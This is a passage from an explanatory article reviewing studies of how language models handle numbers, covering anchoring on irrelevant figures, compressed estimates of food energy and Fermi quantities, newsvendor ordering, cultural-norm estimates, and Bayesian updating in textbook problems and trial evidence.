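- with the high or the low anchor, described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and followed by a question about whether the answer is higher or lower;
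- with the same high or low number, described as coming from a "reliable reference source".

The model receives each version in a separate conversation, without tools or web search. Jhang repeats all five versions with a different answer format, for a total of 500 prompts per model.

Jhang uses a logarithmic version of the anchoring index, on which a model that answers 1,000 after seeing 1,350 and 800 after seeing 600 scores ln(1.25)/ln(2.25), or about 0.28. Jhang calculates one index for the random numbers and another for the reliable source, and calls the second minus the first source selectivity.

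The two indices together are more informative than either one alone.

| Index for the "random" number | Index for the "reliable" number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The model knows the answer or ignores all hints |
| Near 0 | Well above 0 | The model is unsure and takes account of the source |
| Well above 0 | About the same | The model follows the number regardless of its source |

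Selectivity does not measure accuracy. The "reliable" numbers are all wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that knows the answer is right to ignore them and will have a selectivity of zero.

Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with low and high reasoning budgets. Jhang used a trial run with ten other questions to screen out models that already knew the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash failed this screening, so Jhang treated their anchoring results as descriptive and ran no formal tests on them. Most of the questions came from a benchmark designed to be unfamiliar, so these failures show how quickly such a benchmark can go out of date.

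For random numbers and a single requested estimate, Qwen3-8B had a mean index of about 0.95. Its answers after the high anchor were therefore about 2.15 times as large as its answers after the low one. Copying the anchors exactly would have given a ratio of 2.25. The mean index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, which corresponds to a difference of about 3 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small mean indices. (Asking for several estimates at once changed the figures, raising the index in gpt-oss-120b and lowering it in Qwen3-8B.)

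The small effect in GPT-6.1 Sol is weak evidence about anchoring, because that model failed the screening for known answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed, so their small effects are better evidence that they can disregard a random number. Neither model showed a statistically significant pull in the formal tests. Jhang adds that this doesn't establish that the effect is zero, and with 50 questions a small pull could go undetected.

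Qwen3-8B's result is descriptive too, but the effect is so large that the lack of a formal test hardly matters. The model may well have been able to answer few of the questions unaided. That would explain the anchor's strong influence, but it wouldn't justify copying a number that the prompt described as random. The anchor was always within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, so a reader with a rough idea of the answer might suspect that someone had chosen it. Copying it would even have been a good strategy in this experiment, since the error would never have exceeded 50 per cent. But a model using that strategy would have to disregard the prompt's description of the number, and it would do badly if the number really were random.

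Jhang ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and gpt-oss-120b with reasoning set to medium, so the comparison can't show whether size or reasoning made the difference. The result is still relevant in practice, because developers who want a cheap, fast model often choose a small one with reasoning off.

### How the number reaches the model

In practice, a misleading number is more likely to come from a document, a search result or an earlier message than from a remark about slot machines, and it will usually look relevant. *AnchorBench* (Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that separately varies how the anchor enters the prompt and whether it is irrelevant or plausible. The paper tests fourteen models, ten with published parameters and four frontier models available only through an online service.

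The size of the effect depended strongly on the pathway, meaning the way the number was presented, so a single anchoring score for a model can be misleading. When the anchor came through one of the stronger pathways, plausible anchors usually moved the estimates more than irrelevant ones did.

Anchors generally had less influence the further they were from the answer the evidence supported. The decline was clearest on the two pathways labeled "External" and "RAG" in the benchmark. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. A sensible estimator would show a similar decline, because a retrieved figure close to its own estimate is believable, while one that is ten times too large is probably a mistake or refers to something else. The decline also means that moderately wrong numbers are the most dangerous, and they are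 also the hardest wrong numbers for a user to notice.

If the same pattern holds for numbers labelled as random, Jhang's anchors were close enough to the truth that they could have had a strong effect. In that case, the small indices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b are more reassuring than they would have been with absurd anchors.

Borjigin and colleagues also found that some frontier models came within 10 points of the correct answer more than 95 per cent of the time without an anchor, yet plausible anchors still moved their estimates. Anchors can therefore affect a model that has enough evidence to get close to the right answer, not only one that has nothing else to go on.

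A model whose answer falls within the 10-point margin may still be uncertain. If the right answer is 60, a model that says 55 counts as accurate but may have reason to move toward a plausible figure of 65. How much of the movement was a mistake depends on how reliable the number seemed and how precisely the evidence determined the answer. Jhang's results suggest that at least some recent models aren't swayed by obviously irrelevant numbers, and this finding doesn't show that frontier models are.

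### Which models and prompts still show the effect

Irrelevant numbers still most clearly move the estimates of small models that answer without reasoning. Qwen3-8B's estimates followed random numbers almost completely in late 2026, and those of the small models in SynAnchors had moved substantially even for slot machines. For large recent models, there is little evidence that a number has much effect when the prompt clearly labels it as random. But that conclusion rests mainly on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and on anchors at a single distance from the truth.

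Results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o show that a generally capable model can anchor, but they are a poor guide to how much GPT-6.1 Sol does. Jhang mentions earlier work in which the stronger GPT models stayed anchored even after an instruction to ignore the hint. The newer results don't prove that developers have solved the problem, since the newer models also know more of the answers.

Measured anchoring depends as much on the choice of question as on the choice of model. Anchoring is most likely when the model is unsure, such as when it estimates the resale value of an unusual object or the cost of a project that nobody has attempted before. Standard test questions have answers that people can look up, and strong models increasingly know them. Finding little anchoring on such a test is therefore weak evidence about the estimates people most need help with.

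Presentation also matters. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different personas, anchor distances, questions and ways of delivering the anchor, producing 2,430 versions of nominally the same experiment. Two researchers who each reported only one version could reach different conclusions.

Numbers that still affect strong models tend to look like part of the task. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about an earlier evaluation, although the effect was tiny in some of them and the earlier score was only part of what changed. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), Claude often replaced its own price with the user's after a single follow-up, "Are you sure?", even when the user's price was implausible. Social pressure may explain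 that result as well as anchoring does. In both cases the number, unlike one from a slot machine, came with an apparent reason to take it seriously.

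## Do models drift toward a typical value when no anchor is given?

Many language models drift toward a typical value even when the prompt contains no anchor, especially when they answer without working through the problem. The drift is clearly an error when the prompt gives the exact figure the answer depends on, such as the weight of a portion of food. Models also seem to shrink their guesses about uncertain quantities toward a typical value, but the available evidence suggests they shrink some of those guesses too little. In some forecasting tasks, their estimates are plainly too far from the typical value.

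### Calories in an exactly stated weight of food

In November 2026, Riccio and colleagues published a test of whether models' estimates of the energy in a food rise in proportion to its weight. They drew 168 foods at random from a US Department of Agriculture database and asked seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to estimate the energy in each food at nine weights. These ranged from a quarter of the default weight to four times the default, which is the weight the department's dietary survey assigns when someone reports eating a food but doesn't say how much.

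The main measure is elasticity, the proportional change in the estimate per proportional change in the weight. If the elasticity is β, multiplying the weight by *m* multiplies the estimate by

$$m^{\beta}$$

If estimates scale proportionally, the elasticity β is 1. Suppose a food has 200 kilocalories per 100 grams and a default amount of 100 grams. A model with an elasticity of 0.7 that estimates the calories in the default amount correctly will estimate 76 kilocalories for 25 grams, when the correct value is 50. For 400 grams it will estimate 528, when the correct value is 800.

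In the table below, the three middle columns show the models' average estimate divided by the correct value. The last column shows the median error when Riccio and colleagues asked directly for the food's energy density (energy per 100 grams).

| Model | Elasticity | Quarter of default | Default | Four times default | Density error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.979 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 15.0% |
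| gpt-oss-20b | 0.978 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 14.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.954 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 9.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.709 | 1.47 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 12.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.694 | 1.68 | 1.04 | 0.77 | 10.7% |
| Phi-4 | 0.692 | 1.83 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.548 | 2.30 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 21.0% |

All seven elasticities are significantly below 1, but the first three models scale almost proportionally. The other four compress severely, overestimating the smallest portions by 47 to 130 per cent and underestimating the largest by 20 to 34 per cent. Their average estimates at the default amount are within 10 per cent of the correct value, so a test that used only ordinary portions would not have revealed the problem.

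The prompt states the weight exactly, so this compression can't be a sensible response to uncertainty about it. The models also read the weight correctly. Six of them repeated it to within 2 per cent in at least 98.6 per cent of their answers, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 94.6 per cent. Ignorance of the food can't explain the pattern either, because a wrong energy density would still leave the elasticity at 1. Three of the four models with severe compression even gave more accurate densities than Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-20b, whose estimates scaled almost perfectly with weight.

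These models had the two numbers they needed but failed to multiply them. When Riccio and colleagues put the correct density in the prompt, the elasticities of Mistral-Small, Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4 rose from about 0.7 to between 0.97 and 1.00. The elasticity of Llama-3.1-8B rose only to 0.78, and its answers became less accurate. It repeated the figure for 100 grams in 28 per cent of them.

Riccio and colleagues propose a two-step remedy in which the model estimates the food's energy density from a prompt that contains no weight, and ordinary code then multiplies that density by the weight. For Llama-3.3-70B, this reduced the typical error at the smallest portion from a factor of 1.77 to a factor of 1.20. All four models with severe compression became more accurate at both the smallest and largest portions. Because the code scales the estimate correctly with weight, the only remaining error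 is in the density. The remedy can therefore make estimates slightly worse for a model that already scales well. Qwen3.5's densities tended to be 9 per cent too low, and its two-step estimates were a little worse than its direct ones at every weight tested.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. The results in the table come from a prompt that gave the model the role of estimator in a food-logging app and required it to state the weight as well as the energy. When Riccio and colleagues instead asked a plain question and told the models to reply with only a number, five of the seven compressed their estimates more. Qwen3.5's elasticity fell from 0.979 to 0.696. Phi-4's fell to 0.294, so doubling the food raised its estimate by only 23 per cent. Only gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, still raised its estimates almost in proportion to the amount of food.

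Prompting the four models with severe compression to think step by step raised their elasticities on the plain question to between 0.92 and 1.04. Their reasoning nearly always included the energy density. The two-step method was still more accurate, and it doesn't require a long answer for each entry in a food diary.

### Blending a remembered serving with a calculation

A model with an elasticity of 0.7 might calculate correctly in some answers and, in others, ignore the weight and give the energy of a usual serving, so that only its average is compressed. Or it might blend the two figures in every answer. Riccio and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by reading the probabilities that each model assigned to all the numbers it could write next.

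For each food, they took the model's answer when the prompt gave no amount as the remembered value, *R*. The computed value, *C*, was the model's own density multiplied by the stated weight. Switching between the two should put probability near both *R* and *C*. Blending should put it around one value in between:

$$\log(\text{estimate}) = w \log C + (1-w)\log R$$

This is the shrinkage formula on a logarithmic scale. In the earlier example, the computed value for 25 grams is 50 kilocalories. If the model's usual serving has 260, a switching model would sometimes give 50 and sometimes 260. A blending model with a *w* of 0.75 would give about 76 nearly every time.

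Blending fitted better in all seven models. In the severe compressors, the middle of the distribution lay between *R* and *C* in 74 to 81 per cent of the prompts tested, and few prompts had substantial probability at both ends. The weight on the computed value was typically between 0.71 and 0.80 in three of these models and only 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B. These weights were close to the models' elasticities. The blend probably has more than two components, since some of the pull was toward the energy in 100 grams of the food.

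Asking the same model several times and averaging the answers doesn't remove the compression, because the whole distribution shifts. The spread of the probabilities doesn't reliably show the error either. The central 80 per cent of the distribution should contain the right answer about 80 per cent of the time, but it did so in only 4 to 67 per cent of prompts, depending on the model.

### Ordering stock near the middle of the range

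Inventory decisions provide a second case in which the prompt contains everything the model needs. In the newsvendor problem, a shop must decide how many units to order before it learns the demand, and unsold units are worthless. If each unit sells for *p* and costs *c*, the order *q* that maximises expected profit satisfies

$$P(\text{demand} \le q) = \frac{p-c}{p}$$

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) set the price at 12 and told models that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order is 225 when the cost is 3 (a ratio of 0.75) and 75 when the cost is 9 (a ratio of 0.25). Each model placed orders over repeated rounds and was told the demand and its profit after each one. The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment that Liu and colleagues use for comparison.

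| | Average order at a cost of 3 | Average order at a cost of 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −11 |

The models hardly changed their orders when the cost changed. People made 29 per cent of the correct adjustment between the two conditions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o made 5 per cent, and LLaMA-8B moved slightly in the wrong direction. Fear of unsold stock can't explain this, because it would lower orders at both costs, and orders at the higher cost were far too large. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to anchoring on the mean demand of about 150. The two GPT models' orders were somewhat above the mean, so they seem to drift toward a region near the middle of the range rather than toward the mean itself.

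A model that barely changes its answers can look accurate by luck. When Liu and colleagues used a skewed distribution of demand, the best order at the lower cost was 165, and GPT-4o ordered 166 on average. But it had ordered 176 when the best order was 225.

GPT-4o did much better when the prompt included the formula. In an experiment that also raised demand to between 901 and 1,200, its average orders at the two costs were 1,126 and 976, while the best orders were 1,125 and 975. GPT-4 was within about 13 units of the best orders. LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,000 at both costs, even with the formula.

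### Guesses about very large and very small quantities

Compression is harder to interpret when the answer is uncertain. Fermi problems ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee participants drank at a conference. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 of these problems from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1 and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2.

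Depending on the model, 30 to 63 per cent of answers to these problems were wrong by more than a factor of 100. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič plotted the error against the logarithm of the true answer, leaving out the most extreme quantities, and found slopes from −0.21 to −0.48. Adding 1 gives the equivalent elasticities, 0.52 to 0.79, which are similar to those of the severe compressors in the food study. The typical fitted line crossed zero error at about 10<sup>6.3</sup>, or two million. With the median slope of −0.37, the estimate would be about ten times too low for a quantity of one billion and about 17 times too high for a quantity of one thousand.

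These slopes show that the models compress their estimates, but not that they compress them too much. Even the best possible estimator produces compressed estimates when its evidence is poor. Mistakes in the answer key would also contribute to the compression, because an answer that is wrongly high makes an accurate estimate look too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 per cent of the problems as possible answer-key mistakes, too few to account for most of the error.

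A more informative test is to predict the truth from the estimates, where a slope above 1 indicates too much shrinkage. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted this line to recalibrate the models' answers, the slope was below 1, so they had to move the estimates closer together to reduce the errors. The guesses were therefore too extreme for how little the models knew, even though they looked compressed when plotted against the truth. This result applies to a typical problem from this set, and the models may still shrink too much on particular kinds of question.

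The crossing point is also weaker evidence of a typical value than it seems. With a slope of −0.37, a general tendency to guess ten times too high would raise the crossing point by a factor of about 500, and every model did guess too high on average in the main experiment. Mistral-7B's line crosses zero at 10<sup>16</sup>, which is too large to be a typical answer. Two million is where overestimation and underestimation balance, and the models may not be moving toward that number.

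The prompts required the models to answer before giving their reasoning, with any separate thinking mode turned off, so the reasoning couldn't improve the number. Even so, compression nearly disappeared in two of the better models on a second set of problems, from the Science Olympiad. The slope was −0.06 for gpt-oss-20b and about zero for Qwen3.6-27B.

### Why thirty answers are barely better than one

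Averaging many guesses reduces error if the mistakes cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this by combining the answers of up to thirty copies of the same model. They divided each error into three parts: the model's overall bias, the additional error that all its answers to a particular problem share, and the random variation between answers, which is the only part that averaging reduces.

The shared error accounted for a median of 91 per cent of the variance. In terms of squared error, a team of *N* copies is worth

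$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent answers, where ρ is the shared proportion. For thirty copies and a ρ of 0.906, that is 1.1. Teams of thirty reduced the average error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If the answers to each problem had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

Compression explains a median of only 17 per cent of the shared error. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the compression, different models' errors on the same problems still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. A combination of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 per cent less error than teams made from each model alone, but it didn't significantly outperform the team made from its best model.

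Letting copies of a model debate mainly made them agree. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team of five had fallen by 93 per cent, but the error they shared had hardly changed. The total error was 2.1 per cent lower than for a single answer, and the debate took fifteen times as much computation. Models that revised their own answers without seeing any others improved by at least as much. Agreement between the copies is therefore almost no evidence that their answer is right.

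Recalibration also had a modest benefit, reducing the error of single answers by a median of 2.7 per cent, mainly by correcting the models' tendency to guess too high. It couldn't separate the large estimates that were too large from those that were correct, so it left the shared error on individual problems almost unchanged.

Using a calculator for the multiplication greatly improved the food estimates but made the Fermi estimates worse. When models listed the factors of a Fermi problem and a program multiplied them, the team error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52 to 67 per cent. In the food problem, one factor is exact and the models estimate the other fairly accurately, but in a Fermi problem every factor may be a guess, and the errors compound even when the multiplication is correct.

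### Differences between societies

Compressed estimates can also make groups look more alike than they are. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 situations, such as arguing at a party. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

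The models' estimates varied only 43 to 49 per cent as much between societies as the survey averages did. Part of the variation in the survey is sampling noise, but removing it raised these figures only to between 47 and 54 per cent. Within a society, the models' ratings of different situations varied more than people's ratings did, so the models weren't compressing every number.

The models' estimates also only weakly matched which societies were more permissive, with an average correlation with the survey of between 0.23 and 0.33. To minimise squared error, estimates that have a correlation of *r* with the truth should vary *r* times as much as the truth. The models' estimates should therefore have varied only about 23 to 33 per cent as much as the survey averages, but they varied 43 to 49 per cent as much, which is too much despite the reduced variation. The comparison is rough because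 it uses averages over the 150 situations, but the gap remains after Eriksson and colleagues correct both measures for noise.

Whether the models shrink too much therefore depends on what the estimates are used for. Shrinking further toward the overall mean would reduce the average error in estimates of a single country's rating. But it would also further understate the differences between countries, which the models already estimate at less than half their true size. Better knowledge of the societies would improve both kinds of estimate.

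How well the estimates matched the survey varied widely by topic. GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation of 0.62 with the survey for kissing, but only 0.07 for talking. Asking in the local language removed 22 to 69 per cent of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, although the added differences weren't consistently more accurate. When the prompt named no society, the models' default was closer to an American value than to a global one. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match.

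### A typical value learned during the conversation

A model can also pick up a typical value from earlier examples in the same conversation. BayesBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, tested models on lengths, positions and other quantities in three overlapping ranges. Each prompt included previous items from the current range and the model's answers to them. Llama-4 Maverick, for example, overestimated the lower ratios of line lengths and underestimated the higher ones, moving its estimates toward the middle of the range it had been seeing. People do much the same in similar experiments.

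Blurring the images should strengthen this pull. The published scores only partly show whether it did, because they combine two kinds of blur with three other changes. A model gains a point for each of these five changes that doesn't weaken the pull and loses a point for each that does.

A full score of 5 implies that neither kind of blur weakened the pull. GPT-5 Mini scored 5 on two of the three tasks that used images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 VL did so on one each. In the other 23 combinations of model and task, the effect of blur can't be inferred from the score. Qwen2.5 VL also scored −2 on line ratios, so a model that adjusts sensibly on one task may not do so on another.

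### Forecasts that return to the mean too slowly

Some models make the opposite error when they forecast a series of numbers. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed models 40 past values of a random process and asked them to forecast later ones. In this process, each value depends partly on the one before, and the best forecast of the next value is

$$\text{mean} + \rho\,(\text{latest value} - \text{mean})$$

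Here ρ is the persistence of the process, between 0 and 1. The formula has the same form as the one for shrinking a noisy measurement, with ρ as the weight on the latest value. If the mean is 100, the latest value is 140 and ρ is 0.5, the best forecast is 120. A forecaster who believes ρ is 0.8 will forecast 132, which is too close to the latest value.

Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made forecasts that implied more persistence than the process had, so the forecasts shrank too little toward the mean. Forecasts from the larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, implied a persistence close to the true value.

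Liu and colleagues found a related overreaction in the newsvendor experiment. Demand in each round was independent of demand in the last, so the latest figure should not have affected the next order. But when demand was evenly distributed, GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed their largest misses by moving their next order toward the latest demand in 83 to 100 per cent of cases. People did so in 17 to 38 per cent of cases and usually left their order unchanged. The GPT models' average orders stayed near the middle of the range even though their individual orders moved toward the latest demand, so the same set of answers can show both errors, a pull toward the middle and an overreaction to the latest figure.

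Which error a model makes seems to depend on what other information it can use. A question about an unusual portion of food suggests a familiar serving size, and the model's estimate stays too close to it. When a model forecasts a series of numbers, the latest value is prominent, and the forecast stays too close to that value. This is only a plausible interpretation, because it compares separate experiments on different models, and none of them varied both kinds of information together.

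### Do these results apply to frontier models?

The most detailed evidence comes from Riccio and colleagues, who tested small and medium-sized open models but no commercial ones. Their results probably overstate how badly a frontier model with time to reason would scale a portion of food, because reasoning removed most of the compression in the models they tested, and the multiplication is trivial for a model that writes it out. The four models with severe compression were also the four oldest in the study. Size mattered less, since Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of the seven and still had an elasticity of 0.694.

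Recent models may still drift toward a typical value when an app asks for an immediate number. Estimates from Qwen3.5, released in 2026, scaled almost perfectly in the food-logging format but were severely compressed when the model was asked a plain question. A developer who turns off reasoning to save time or money can't assume that good results with reasoning on will carry over.

The Fermi results are a weaker guide to frontier models, because Fortuna and Bertalanič tested neither frontier models nor extended reasoning. More knowledge should reduce both the errors and the compression, as the stronger models' results on the Science Olympiad problems suggest. The newsvendor and forecasting experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. They show that the errors can occur, but not how large they are in current systems.

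The study of social norms is the most relevant to frontier models, since it used leading commercial models from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reasoned before answering, typically for around 300 tokens, but they understated the differences between societies about as much as the two models that answered directly. Reasoning helps a model use a weight or a price that it already has, but it can't supply facts about a society that the model never learned.

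## Do models give base rates and new evidence the right weight?

Models give base rates and new evidence almost exactly the right weight when a problem states every number and they can work through it before answering. Some models that answer without reasoning make large errors when similar numbers appear in a story. Forecasting is harder to assess because nobody supplies the base rate or the strength of the evidence, so researchers can only compare a model's probabilities with what happened. These comparisons found that one forecasting system was too cautious and that a newer one apparently was not.

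### Problems that state every number

The clinic problem, with a base rate of 10 per cent and a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, comes from Experiment C of Jhang's study. The main experiment used 20 newly written scenarios because models might remember famous ones. Each scenario appeared with base rates of 1, 10 and 30 per cent and with two tests, one as accurate as the clinic's and one that detects 80 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. A positive result from the second test is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 16 instead of 9. The correct answers range from 8.3 to 87.3 per cent.

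All the models were almost perfect when they gave a single answer. The slope that estimates the weight on the base rate, which should be 1, was between 1.0000 and 1.0017. The average error was 0.022 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and at most 0.003 for the others. Rounding the correct answers to two decimal places would by itself produce an average error of about 0.002.

The slopes rule out base-rate neglect, and errors this small rule out conservatism too.

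People often neglect base rates in such problems when the numbers are percentages, and do better with counts of people. The models' slopes were already close to 1 with percentages, and were just as close with counts out of 10,000. Jhang ran no formal tests on this experiment because a trial run had already shown near-perfect scores.

Experiment C mainly tests arithmetic, because the prompt gives each quantity and specifies that the person is drawn at random from those who tested positive. The answer goes on the last line, so a model can write out its working first. Kahneman and Tversky's participants had a harder task because they had to judge how strongly a personality sketch suggested that someone was an engineer.

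The answer format could still introduce a small error. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, Claude Sonnet 5.5's slope fell to 0.94 and its average error rose to about 1 point. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates remained almost perfect.

### Similar problems told as stories

Jhang then ran a small pilot with the numbers in prose narratives. When giving a single direct answer, GPT-4o mini was off by 10.9 percentage points on average, and Qwen3-8B, which had been almost perfect in Experiment C, was off by 29.9. Each average covers only four problems, so one answer that was 40 points off would add 10 points to it.

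A larger follow-up gave similar results. It used eight stories, each stating the base rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate. The models answered each story on five scales, including the usual 0 to 100, and Jhang converted all the answers to percentages.

| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Average error of direct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | On, low effort | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Off | 11.1 |
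| GPT-4o mini | None | 15.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | Off | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 26.3 |

Reasoning seems to matter more than size here. Nemotron has about as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, but its error was close to that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The unusual scales probably raised some of these errors. In a later experiment with four models, answering on a scale of 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100 added 7 to 12 points to the error. But the scales can't explain Qwen3-8B's result, because its direct answers on the ordinary percentage scale had an even larger average error of 37.3 points.

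Many of Qwen3-8B's answers repeated a number from the story. On the percentage scale, 14 of its 32 answers across four ways of asking were within 0.75 points of one of the three percentages in the text. Repeating the detection rate in effect gives the base rate no weight, and repeating the base rate gives the test none. Jhang's measure counts both kinds of repetition, and the average error doesn't show whether the answers were too high or too low. The results therefore show that these models combined the numbers badly, but not whether they neglected the base rate or the evidence.

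Making the numbers harder to repeat didn't help. On the scale of 0 to 13, the share of responses that contained a number from the problem fell from 31 per cent to 1 per cent, but the average error rose by about 7 points.

The stories may not be the main reason for the poor results. Experiment C let models write out their working, but the follow-up asked for a single estimate, with reasoning turned off in most models. Jhang also ran Qwen3-8B through a different service. Another follow-up suggests that the missing working matters a great deal. Four models missed by an average of 5.1 points when they answered Bayesian problems directly, and by 0.8 when the prompt asked them to work through the arithmetic.

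### A hospital puzzle and a double standard

Outside textbook problems, people usually have to supply the base rate and the strength of the evidence themselves. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on such a puzzle, which Cao and colleagues had given to people in 2019. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor. They were then told either that the man had recently performed surgery or that the woman had, and estimated again.

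The models also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji used these percentages and each model's first estimate to calculate what its second estimate should have been under Bayes' rule. The test therefore checks whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, without comparing them to a known correct answer.

Across 420 sessions per model, the second estimates were close to the calculated ones, about as close as those of the 294 people in the earlier experiment. This is only weak evidence that the models use base rates well, because in at least 99 per cent of sessions they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. The likelihood ratio is then infinite and the calculated answer is 100 per cent whatever the base rate, so a model could give that answer while ignoring the base rate completely.

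Question order also affected the models' answers, and more strongly than it affected people's. When the questions about surgery rates came first, all 210 of Claude's final estimates were 100 per cent. When they came last, its median estimate was 95 per cent. That is inconsistent with the rate of zero that the model then gave for nurses, but it may be more sensible than the zero. If the man and the woman were equally likely to be the doctor at first, 95 per cent implies that surgery is 19 times as common among doctors as among nurses. Unlike a rate of zero, that ratio allows for a mistaken or loosely worded report.

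In other experiments, Vitali and Banaji asked the models to rate the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had reasoned in the same way and concluded that the man was more likely to be the doctor. Participants in the human study had condemned this person, often as sexist, and the models did so more harshly. This is a judgement about a person, not a wrongly weighted estimate, but it means that a model may use a base rate in its own answer and still object when someone else does. That could matter when people ask a model to review an estimate that relies on group statistics.

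### Testimony in old criminal trials

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how a model revises its estimate when evidence arrives in pieces. They used trial transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, divided each trial into pieces of evidence, and had a model play the court. The model received the evidence over three rounds. In each round, it updated its belief in the defendant's guilt and then chose to convict or acquit.

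Cheng and colleagues calculated approximate Bayesian answers for trials in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, using ratings of how strong each piece was. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the ratings, and human raters largely agreed with them. The calculated answers correlated moderately with the larger models' beliefs and more weakly with the smaller models' beliefs.

A correlation between a model's beliefs and the Bayesian answers can't show that the model gives base rates and new evidence the right weight. A model that moved only half as far as it should after every piece of evidence would be conservative, but its beliefs could still correlate almost perfectly with those answers.

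Cheng and colleagues also presented the same evidence in two orders, with the most incriminating pieces either first or last. Under Bayes' rule, the order shouldn't matter once the court has heard everything. But the models convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when prompted to follow Bayes' rule.

Only the last round fairly tests the effect of evidence order, because until then the model has seen different evidence in the two conditions. After the first round, GPT-5 with Bayesian instructions convicted in 87 per cent of trials when the incriminating evidence came first and 22 per cent when it came last. A perfect reasoner would also show a large gap at that stage.

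Cheng and colleagues interpret the order effect as a primacy bias, in which models discount later evidence that conflicts with their first impression. This resembles conservatism, but it affects late evidence more than early. It is hard to infer from verdicts how much weight models give the evidence, because a verdict has only two possible outcomes. If many of a model's beliefs are close to the threshold for conviction, a small change in those beliefs can reverse many verdicts.

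The weights also depend on the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues described other updating rules in the prompt, including the weighted form of Bayes' rule, the larger models could imitate a court that reacted too little or too much to the evidence.

### Does the conservatism test measure conservatism?

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, including conservatism. They gave each model three reasons to prefer option A to option B, followed by the conclusion that A is clearly better. They then gave three new reasons to prefer B and asked the model to rate its preference on a seven-point scale. In a second version, they swapped the two options' roles so that a real difference in quality wouldn't affect the score. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the model tends to prefer whichever option was supported first. GPT-4o scored 0.33.

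This test mainly measures order preference. Suppose all six reasons are equally strong and a model gives each half the weight it should. The three reasons for A still cancel the three for B, so the model is indifferent and scores zero, even though it is strongly conservative. A model gets a positive score only if it gives earlier material more weight than later material.

Malberg and colleagues treat the prompt's conclusion that A is clearly better as the model's prior belief, but the model may take it as advice from the user and defer to it. The prompt also gives no likelihood ratios, so nobody can calculate how far the model should have moved. GPT-4o's score is evidence that it favoured the first option, much as the models in the trial experiment favoured the evidence they saw first, but it doesn't measure how much weight GPT-4o gives to new evidence.

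### Forecasts that stay too close to 50 per cent

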